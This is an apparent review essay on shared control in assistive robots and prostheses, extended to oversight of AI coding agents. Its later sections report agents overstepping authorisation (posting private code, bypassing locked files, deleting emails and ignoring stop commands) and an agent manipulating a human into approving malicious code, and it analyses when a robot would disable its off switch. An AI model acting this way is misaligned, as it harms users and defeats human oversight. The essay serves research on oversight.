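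Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart, with λ at 0 or 1. Legible motion raised the average intuitiveness rating from 5.1 to 8.3 and reduced the average joystick input by 27%. Reaches took 12% longer, so the total input per reach fell by only about 18%. The researchers didn't pause these runs to ask questions, because stopping the arm midway could have been unsafe. The results therefore show that people steered less, but they don't directly show that people knew what the arm had inferred.

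Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software assigns a high probability to the wrong goal. Legible motion should make such an error easier to notice, but the arm also has its largest share of control when confidence is high. The legibility term also does not depend on confidence, so the arm exaggerates its path just as much when the leading goal has a probability of 51% as when it has 99%. A user could therefore mistake a guess for certainty.

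### What to put on a display

A display can show the inference without making the arm take a longer path. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of feedback from their group's earlier camera-based system. Twenty-five people used a robot arm to shelve groceries and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. The rules for inference and blending were the same for all four. After each task, participants chose the version they preferred.

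| Version | What the user saw or heard | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple visual | A box around the inferred object, on a tablet | 24% | 48% |
| Detailed visual | Boxes around all candidates, with names and confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Simple spoken | The object's name whenever the inference changed | 12% | 16% |
| Detailed spoken | The name and confidence of each candidate above 40% | 0% | 8% |
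| Assistance without feedback | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick alone | Nothing | 4% | 8% |

With each of the four kinds of feedback, the software had the right goal more of the time and changed its inferred goal less often. The software infers the goal from the joystick, so people must have steered differently when they knew what it had inferred. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure, which suggests that showing the inferred goal was enough. Neither measure shows whether people finished sooner.

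Feedback had less effect on trust. Only the simple visual version raised trust significantly, from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7, and only in the sorting task. The detailed versions seem to have been harder to use when there was more to look at. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but ignored them while sorting, and another couldn't concentrate because of the detailed speech.

Showing the goal is not always enough. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people control a robot arm while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the real scene. One group saw a sphere around the inferred goal, one saw the sphere and the planned path, and one saw neither. The group that saw the path left the controls alone for 58% of the movement, compared with 33% for the group that saw neither. The sphere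 alone did not significantly change how long people left the controls alone or how predictable they found the robot. Usability ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

The two studies measured different things. Knowing the inferred goal helps a user decide whether to correct it, but the user may not want to give up control without also knowing the route, especially when the arm has to move away from an object before grasping it.

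#### When the display changes what a push means

If users can see the inference, their joystick input means something different. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, found that people gave less input when a screen showed the probability of each goal. They then changed the user model to allow for this:

cost = change in distance to the goal + b(g) × size of the push

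The software assigns a higher probability to a push with a lower cost. The displayed probability of goal g is b(g). If the screen already shows a high probability for the fork, a user who wants the fork has little reason to keep pushing.

Suppose the screen shows an 80% probability that the user wants a fork and a 20% probability that they want a spoon. The two lie in nearly the same direction, and the user keeps pushing toward both. An ordinary user model would leave the probabilities almost unchanged. With the size of the push and the model's other constant set to 1, the new model lowers the fork's probability to 69%, because the continued pushing suggests that the user disagrees with the display.

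When the user lets go, α rises step by step, so the robot treats letting go as approval. In a test with 12 people and three kitchen tasks, this method required significantly less joystick input in every task. But the software would misinterpret a user who lets go because their hand is tired, or who keeps pushing because they haven't looked at the screen.

### How much attention each channel takes

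A tablet lets users check the inference when they want to, but they have to look away from the arm. Augmented reality puts the information beside the objects, but users see it only while looking that way. Legible motion needs no extra equipment, but users have to watch the arm, and its movement can't show how likely the other goals are. Speech and vibration work when users are looking elsewhere, but speech takes time to listen to, and a few vibration patterns can convey only a simple message.

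*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these channels. Ten people taught a robot arm where to move while playing a game on a screen they couldn't watch at the same time as the robot. The feedback came from text and graphics on the game's screen, an augmented-reality headset, a wristband that squeezed and vibrated, or the headset and wristband together.

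The wristband prompted users only when the robot's next movement depended on their goal. Suppose the user could want either of two shelves, one 40 centimetres above the other. From a metre away, moving toward the midpoint between them makes 98% as much progress as moving toward the correct shelf. From 10 centimetres away, it makes only 45% as much. The robot can therefore wait until it gets close, then vibrate the top and bottom of the band to ask for a push up or down. Waiting avoids unnecessary questions but leaves the user less time to answer.

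People scored higher in the game when they had the wristband, with or without the headset, presumably because they didn't have to keep checking the robot. They spent the least time steering when they used both devices. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen, and some participants found it uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues suggest that the wristband might work as well with a well-placed screen as with the headset, but they didn't test this.

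These studies all used robot arms, which usually move slowly enough for a person to respond. A prosthetic leg completes its swing in about half a second, so its user would have little time to read a display or interpret an exaggerated path.

### Pushing back

The most natural correction is to push harder in the right direction. In a blend, this affects the movement immediately but may not be enough. Liu and colleagues' experiment limited both the user's and the robot's commands to 5 centimetres per second. With α at 0.4, a user pushing directly away from the wrong object could make the arm retreat at 1 centimetre per second. With α at 0.8, the arm would keep moving toward the object at 3 centimetres per second until the software changed its inference.

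Participants who tested *Robot Trajectron V2*, a navigation controller that gives more help near likely goals and obstacles, said it sometimes overrode their commands. The paper links these overrides to the 2.7% of runs that participants did not finish.

Software can also mistake an accidental input for a correction by the user. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) used Argall's distinction between intended and registered signals to build a method that handles unintended inputs. In a test with ten people, it reduced completion time, mode switches, mental workload and frustration. If the method is inaccurate, it could remove an input that the user meant to make.

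#### Learning from a push

Someone within reach of a robot arm can also push the arm. Under impedance control, the arm gives way but returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing if the plan is wrong.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat a person's push on a robot arm as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. When carrying a cup, their robot scores each path by features such as the cup's height above the table, and a push changes the weights of those features. If someone pushes the arm down, the robot infers that it should carry the cup lower and replans the rest of the movement.

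Ten people pushed a robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original path. Their average rating of how well it understood them was 5.1 out of 7 when it learned, compared with 1.7 when it didn't. They did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable, and one person said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

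A push can also teach the robot something the user didn't intend. Someone pushing a cup toward the table may tilt it as well, and the robot may learn that tilting is desirable. In a second experiment with 12 people, Losey and colleagues had the robot change only the weight of the feature that the push had affected most. The robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and the final results were better when both the cup's height and its angle needed correcting. But when only the height was wrong, the robot ended up less accurate about height than when it changed all the weights at once.

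One push on a robot arm doesn't always show what the user wants. Li and Canberk (2021) found in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* that people could convey their aims best when the robot considered a series of pushes together. Methods that learn from pushes are less useful to people who can't reach the arm or push hard enough to move it.

### Gestures and stop commands

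A gesture can be easier than a long push, but the device has to distinguish it from ordinary movement. *Design and Testing of an Emg-Controlled Semi-Active Knee Prosthesis* (Ozhikenov, Nurgizat and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that responds when thigh-muscle activity passes a threshold of about 25% to 30% of its maximum. The knee began to move an average of 185 milliseconds after the muscle signal, but took about 1.05 seconds to reach the commanded angle.

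Fewer than 3% of triggers were false in bench tests. If the same rate applied in daily use, a user taking 1,500 prosthetic steps a day could have up to 45 false triggers. A higher threshold would reduce them but make the user work harder. A distinctive gesture, such as Zaman and colleagues' elbow flap, can also reduce them.

A gesture that opens a prosthetic hand fixes the immediate problem, but the controller can repeat the mistake unless it also learns from the correction. Likewise, after a stop command, the software may repeat the movement if it restarts with the same estimate. The command shows that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is the goal, the route or the speed.

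Letting go of the joystick is a quick way to stop Collier and colleagues' arm, but with Liu and colleagues' arm it gives the robot full control. Someone used to the first arm could therefore make an error worse by letting go to stop the second.

### Asking when uncertain

The machine can also ask the user before it makes a mistake. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, studied a feeding robot that can pick up food in six ways. It compares a pessimistic estimate of success for the best option with an optimistic one for the second best:

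gap = optimistic estimate for second best − pessimistic estimate for best

Suppose the best option has an estimated success rate of 70%, give or take 10 percentage points, and the second best has 50%, give or take 20. The gap between the top of the second option's range and the bottom of the best option's range is 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1. The robot asks for help if this gap is larger than the predicted workload of the question multiplied by a constant.

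To predict workload, the researchers collected ratings from 14 people with mobility limitations, 3 occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 people without them. The first two groups together reported a slightly higher average workload than the third (0.40 versus 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Nineteen people then tried the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. In most trials, it asked about the banana, which was difficult for it to pick up, and picked up the other foods without help. Its success score was 26% higher than when it never asked, and its questions added 47% less to users' workload than when it always asked. The one participant with severe mobility limitations, who has multiple sclerosis, reported low workload with every method. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be because the participant often asks for help in daily life.

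A robot that asks fewer questions to spare users effort can also help them less. In simulation, the robot asked questions about 87% of foods when its workload model was based on people without mobility limitations, and its average success score was 0.67. When the model was based on people with mobility limitations and the therapists, it asked about only 33% of foods, and the score fell to 0.34. The score was 0.29 when the robot never asked and 0.73 when it always asked. It might be better to let users set how often the robot asks.

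Asking the user also depends on the robot detecting when its inference is uncertain. If it has high confidence in a wrong inference, it won't ask, so the user still needs another way to overrule it.

### Why stopping can cause harm

A safe fallback has to account for what the device is holding up and where it is in the movement. A robot arm that stops above an empty table is usually safe, but a prosthetic knee that goes limp under its user's weight may cause a fall. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* lists risks identified by the US Food and Drug Administration, including both unintended movement and the device stopping.

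When a prosthetic hand is holding something, the safest default is usually to keep the current grip without tightening it. The user also needs a reliable way to release the grip, in case the hand is holding another person's fingers or something dangerous. An empty hand can usually stop moving.

A robot arm can generally stop and hold its position, as long as it doesn't drop its load. If it is touching a person, holding still may trap them, so it may need to give way to their push or back off slowly. A feeding robot should move the fork away from the mouth along a clear path. A wheelchair can usually brake smoothly and stay stopped, but on a road crossing the driver may need slow manual control to get out of danger. If the obstacle sensors have failed, the chair should warn the driver that it can no longer prevent collisions.

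#### Legs that have to keep supporting their user

The powered leg in *VUB-CYBERLEGs CYBATHLON 2016 Beta-Prosthesis* has an idle state in which the knee locks straight. Its designers considered this the safest and most predictable state, and either the user or an error detector can trigger it at any time. Locking the knee makes sense when the user is standing but could cause a trip early in the swing.

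Ozhikenov and colleagues' knee responds differently to different faults. When the battery is low, the motor switches off and the joint strongly resists bending. If the EMG or motion signal disappears, the controller switches to its standing state and prevents a new swing until the signal returns. If the program freezes, the processor restarts and the motor's torque drops to zero. Some knees could buckle without that torque, but this one is designed to support the user without its motor. It has no manual lock that works without power, and the researchers have so far tested it only on a bench and with one able-bodied person.

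*Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users* notes that making the knee support the user firmly at all times would interfere with the controlled bending people need when walking down slopes and stairs.

After a stumble, the safest response for a powered knee may be to move. The knee in *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* can interrupt its normal swing to lift the foot higher or lower it to the ground. The editorial *Advances in smart and adaptive prosthetic and wearable technologies* reports that these responses eliminated buckling of the prosthetic knee in the stumbles tested.

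#### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton supporting paralysed legs can't simply switch off its motors either. The one in *Hybrid FES-robot cooperative control of ambulatory gait rehabilitation exoskeleton* locks the motor if the knee moves beyond its limits, then returns the knee to a safe position. It also has a button that cuts all power, which could stop a dangerous movement, but a wearer who depends on the motors might then need someone to catch them. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes a "graceful collapse" as a way to reduce injuries when power fails.

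Even this may not be enough for an exoskeleton that has to keep balancing. *Bioinspired Postural Controllers for a Locked-Ankle Exoskeleton Targeting Complete SCI Users* describes a device that has no stable resting position and whose wearer could not use crutches to recover from a failure. The paper suggests adding backup components that keep the device working after a fault, or an airbag that opens during a fall.

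Designers also can't rely on wearers without sensation in their legs to notice every fault. *Development of VariLeg, an exoskeleton with variable stiffness actuation* describes how the device's developers rated possible failures by how serious, likely and detectable they were, then added protections in the software, electronics and mechanical parts.

There is little evidence of how well such fallbacks work in daily use. Of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, only 36 gave any information about adverse effects. One of those reported that three patients fell. A programming error caused one of the falls, which happened while the patient was moving between sitting and standing.

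## What carries over to people steering other partly autonomous systems

AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that edit files and run commands to carry out written requests. Someone who asks one "why is this page slow?" may want an explanation or a fix. The agent has to infer from a few words what the person wants, much as a prosthetic hand near a table has to infer whether its wearer wants to let go. Aircraft crews have had related difficulties with cockpit automation for decades.

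### One payoff that only the human knows

The assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward:

reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts. Because the two share one payoff, the robot does well only if the human gets what they want.

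In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely and assumes that people act as if alone, it learns from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It then estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the human's own work by 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

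People therefore have a reason to act in ways that give the machine information, as exoskeleton wearers do when they lean to trigger a step. A user model that assumes people ignore the machine will lead to wrong inferences from such actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a turn-taking version of the game, in which the human's best action depends on the robot's current estimate of what the human wants. This fits the finding that people steered robot arms differently once a display showed them the inferred goal.

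The model assumes that the human knows θ from the start. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent choosing one they didn't want. People may know what they want but be unable to list it in advance.

### Why a machine would let someone stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to stopping a machine. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and give the human a chance to stop it.

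Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete an old folder. It estimates a 70% chance that the user wants this. A wanted deletion is worth 10 to the user, and an unwanted one costs 20. The expected values are:

- **Delete at once:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- **Do nothing:** 0
- **Propose it and wait:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is best because the user will stop the deletion in exactly the cases where it would do harm. In general, the advantage of waiting is

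Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Here Δ is 7 − 1, or 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human always makes the right choice, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The advantage of waiting for the user's answer shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. At 99% certainty, deleting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. These values don't include the demand on the user's attention. If answering the question reduced the value of waiting by 1, the agent should still ask at 70% but not at 99%. The feeding robot made a similar trade-off when it weighed its questions against the user's workload.

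#### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not they want the folder deleted. Waiting is then worth 7 − 13e, which is better than deleting at once only if e is below 46%. If the agent is 95% sure that the user wants the deletion, the limit falls to about 10%. If the agent has no doubt, any chance of user error makes waiting worse than deleting at once.

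That may be reasonable in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the toddler argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. A controller may not make that distinction, because it receives only the inputs. If someone's unsteady hand often presses the wrong button, a noisily rational user model treats the errors as poor choices, which gives the machine a reason to override a person who knows exactly what they want.

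#### When the true wish is missing

The calculation also depends on which wishes the agent considers possible. Suppose it considers only two reasons for the request, saving disk space and tidying the project. Deleting the folder serves both, so the agent calculates no benefit from waiting. But if the folder holds the only copy of a password file, the user wants to keep the file, and the agent's model doesn't include that wish.

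As with the unlisted spoon beside the cup, the user's wish is missing from the software's list, but here the consequence is worse. If the user presses stop, software that allows for human error may treat the stop as a mistake, because every wish on its list favours the deletion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left errors in the model itself to future work. They also acknowledge that their robot has no other source of information about the user's wishes. A robot that had one might calculate that it is better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide.

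Making the machine very uncertain to solve this problem can make it less useful. In the simulations, this happened when robots were more uncertain than the evidence justified, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. An agent that can use a computer has a great many actions to choose from, so it may lose more.

### Losing track of the mode

A powered leg that uses its ramp settings on level ground can make its user stumble. Pilots have a similar problem, called mode confusion, when they lose track of what the automation is doing or what their next input will make it do.

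Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator with a flight management system, which can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots were unaware that the automation was controlling engine thrust, so they didn't disconnect the automation. Only four managed it entirely correctly, and one of those said he was just following standard procedure.

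The same input can have different effects in different modes. In one crash that Sarter and Woods discuss, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting it at that point also switched the automation to a descent with the engines at idle. The crew noticed ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. Letting go of a joystick creates a similar risk if it stops one robot arm but gives another full control.

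Older machines did little until their operator acted, while newer ones can carry out long sequences alone. Sarter and Woods point out that a wrong setting on a newer machine may have no visible effect for a long time. The wearer of a prosthetic leg usually feels the error within a step, but a coding agent's user may not notice it until the agent has finished.

Some agents have separate settings for planning and acting, and a display can show which one is on. An agent can also shift between planning and acting because of how it interprets a sentence. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users reported, describes someone who wanted only recommendations and found the agent rewriting the text. No setting had changed, so a mode indicator might not have helped.

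Sarter and Woods recommend having fewer modes, showing what the automation will do next, and signalling changes by sound or touch. They are more cautious about software that blocks mistaken inputs, because it would have to know what the user intended.

### Relying on automation too much or too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, relying on it too much, from *disuse*, neglecting it. Misuse can lead people to monitor a system poorly. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse commonly follows false alarms, which are frequent when designers ignore how rare the real danger is.

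Both occur with assistive devices. A wheelchair driver who looks around less because the chair avoids obstacles may hit a tabletop that its sensors miss. The man who didn't always wear his prosthetic hand, partly because it sometimes failed, could count as an example of disuse. But that label assumes he would have been better off wearing it, and he could judge that better than a designer could.

Requests for approval can have the same effect as false alarms. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent asks before every command, 999 of every 1,000 requests are harmless. Approving without reading then nearly always gives the right result, so the habit is hard to avoid. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a human overseer doesn't ensure reliable oversight, and that prolonged use of AI can erode the skills an overseer needs.

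### How people supervise AI agents

Approval rates fit this concern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

A high approval rate could mean that most commands are safe, but people also fail to refuse dangerous ones. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, the text of one request changed partway through the session to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

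In the folder example, a user who approves every wanted deletion but stops only 13.6% of unwanted ones reduces the value of waiting from 7 to about 1.8. Waiting is still better than deleting at once, which has a value of 1, but most of its advantage is gone. Real users may be more careful than the participants, who weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing most approvals with its classifier.

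Users correct an agent far more often after it has acted than while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that software developers agreed to share. In the sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response. They objected after about 46% of turns, by reporting a failure, asking for a correction or rejecting the work. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. These users were early adopters working on public code, so others may behave differently.

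#### What changes with experience

The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let an AI agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the agent and intervene when something looks wrong instead of approving each step.

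Part of this difference may come from the approval process itself, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, notes that the agent requires approvals by default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit their preferences. It also reports that interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The fall could be due to better models, more trust or less careful checking, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

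The evidence also conflicts on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that on complex tasks the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that overall the agent asked questions less often than users interrupted it, and noted that their figure for questions was much lower than Anthropic's.

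Learning to supervise an agent may also be harder to finish than learning to use an exoskeleton with a fixed torque pattern. An agent's behaviour can change with each new model, so some of what its user has learned may no longer be true.

### How often agents exceed the request

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of AI model and supporting software on everyday tasks, in 6,864 runs. One task was based on a case in which an agent had permission to read a developer forum but posted the user's private code there. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst, and agents that completed more tasks did not overstep less.

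The researchers chose situations where agents were likely to overstep, so 19.2% is not the rate in ordinary use. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions, than when someone had planted malicious instructions (23.5% versus 17.6%). The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when it didn't. Asking may prevent mistakes, but agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways.

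In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three recent models continue 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user. When the user asked only questions, the models edited files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. A human checker disagreed with the automatic judge in three of ten sampled cases, all involving edits to comments or documents rather than working code, so the figures include some fairly harmless edits.

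In another test, the task required a change to a locked file. The models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. A locked file is ambiguous, since someone may have locked it on purpose or its settings may be wrong. When the project's instructions prohibited such changes, two models never got around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did so 13 times. Across all the tests without that rule, average overreach was low, at 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

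Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) also found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that stating limits clearly helped. When they removed the statement of what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. But users can't state limits that haven't occurred to them, and an agent may lose track of the ones they do state.

SmarterArticles describes how Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. On a large inbox, it began deleting emails without approval, apparently because the software lost the instruction when it condensed the emails to fit its memory. It continued after she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. A switch that cuts off an agent's access is more dependable than a stop command the agent has to interpret.

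Users complain more about agents that ask too little than about agents that ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* counts 498 reports of agents going beyond the task, 276 of agents taking consequential steps without permission, and 81 of unnecessary questions. These counts don't show how often each problem happens, since people are less likely to post about an unnecessary question.

### Which findings transfer

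The last column of this table concerns the transfer from assistive devices to AI agents.

| | Assistive devices | Cockpit automation | AI agents | Does the finding transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Usually within seconds, often through the body | Seconds to minutes, mostly through instruments | Seconds to hours; some errors appear much later | Weakened: users can correct an action midway only if they are watching |
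| Who bears the error | Mainly the user | Crew and passengers | The user, colleagues, customers or strangers | Weakened: the user's preferences can't settle how much risk others should bear |
| Reversibility | A wrong reach is easy to undo; a fall is not | Depends on height and time | File edits are often easy to undo; sent messages are not | Transfers: the machine needs more certainty, or permission, before an action that is hard to undo |
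| Range of possible goals | Often a few objects or activities | Set modes and targets | Almost any request, with many unstated limits | Fails for methods that need a complete list of goals; the danger of an unlisted goal transfers |
| Whether the user can judge the result | Usually, by sight or feel | With training and clear displays | Often only with expertise and extra checking | Weakened: acceptance is poorer evidence of success |
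| Whether the machine could behave strategically | Only in narrow ways that designers build in | No | Yes | Fails: users can't assume that the machine's account of its plans is honest |

The difference in feedback also limits what research on the sense of agency can show about working with agents. Most of those experiments compared a movement with what the user expected at that moment, which has no close equivalent when someone reads the result of an hour of an agent's work.

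The row on reversibility is the most straightforward. Digital Watch reports that most agent actions in Anthropic's data were reversible, so an agent could ask only about the irreversible ones and give its user fewer requests to approve. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, users sometimes made this distinction themselves, taking over before a step where a mistake could not be undone.

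The share of an agent's work that users accept can be a misleading sign of its quality. A user notices when a prosthetic hand drops a cup, but finding security flaws in code may take a scanner. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, developers kept 65% of what the agent produced when it wrote nearly all the code they committed, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Yet the code from the first kind of session introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. The tasks may have differed, but the developers evidently didn't reject code in proportion to its flaws.

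Strategic behaviour is the clearest difference between assistive devices and other partly autonomous systems. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot did estimate how readily its user would give in, but only to choose between two bottles. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed. In a cybersecurity test with some safety filters switched off, an agent invented identities and used them to pressure a person into approving malicious code. A human reviewer caught it.

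The assistance game rules out such behaviour by assuming that both players share one payoff. A designer can write that assumption into a model, but training may not produce an agent that satisfies it. Users of a robot arm can generally trust that a box around the inferred object reflects the software's actual estimate. When an agent might be trying to win approval, Neely recommends giving the approver independent information about the action instead of the agent's own account.
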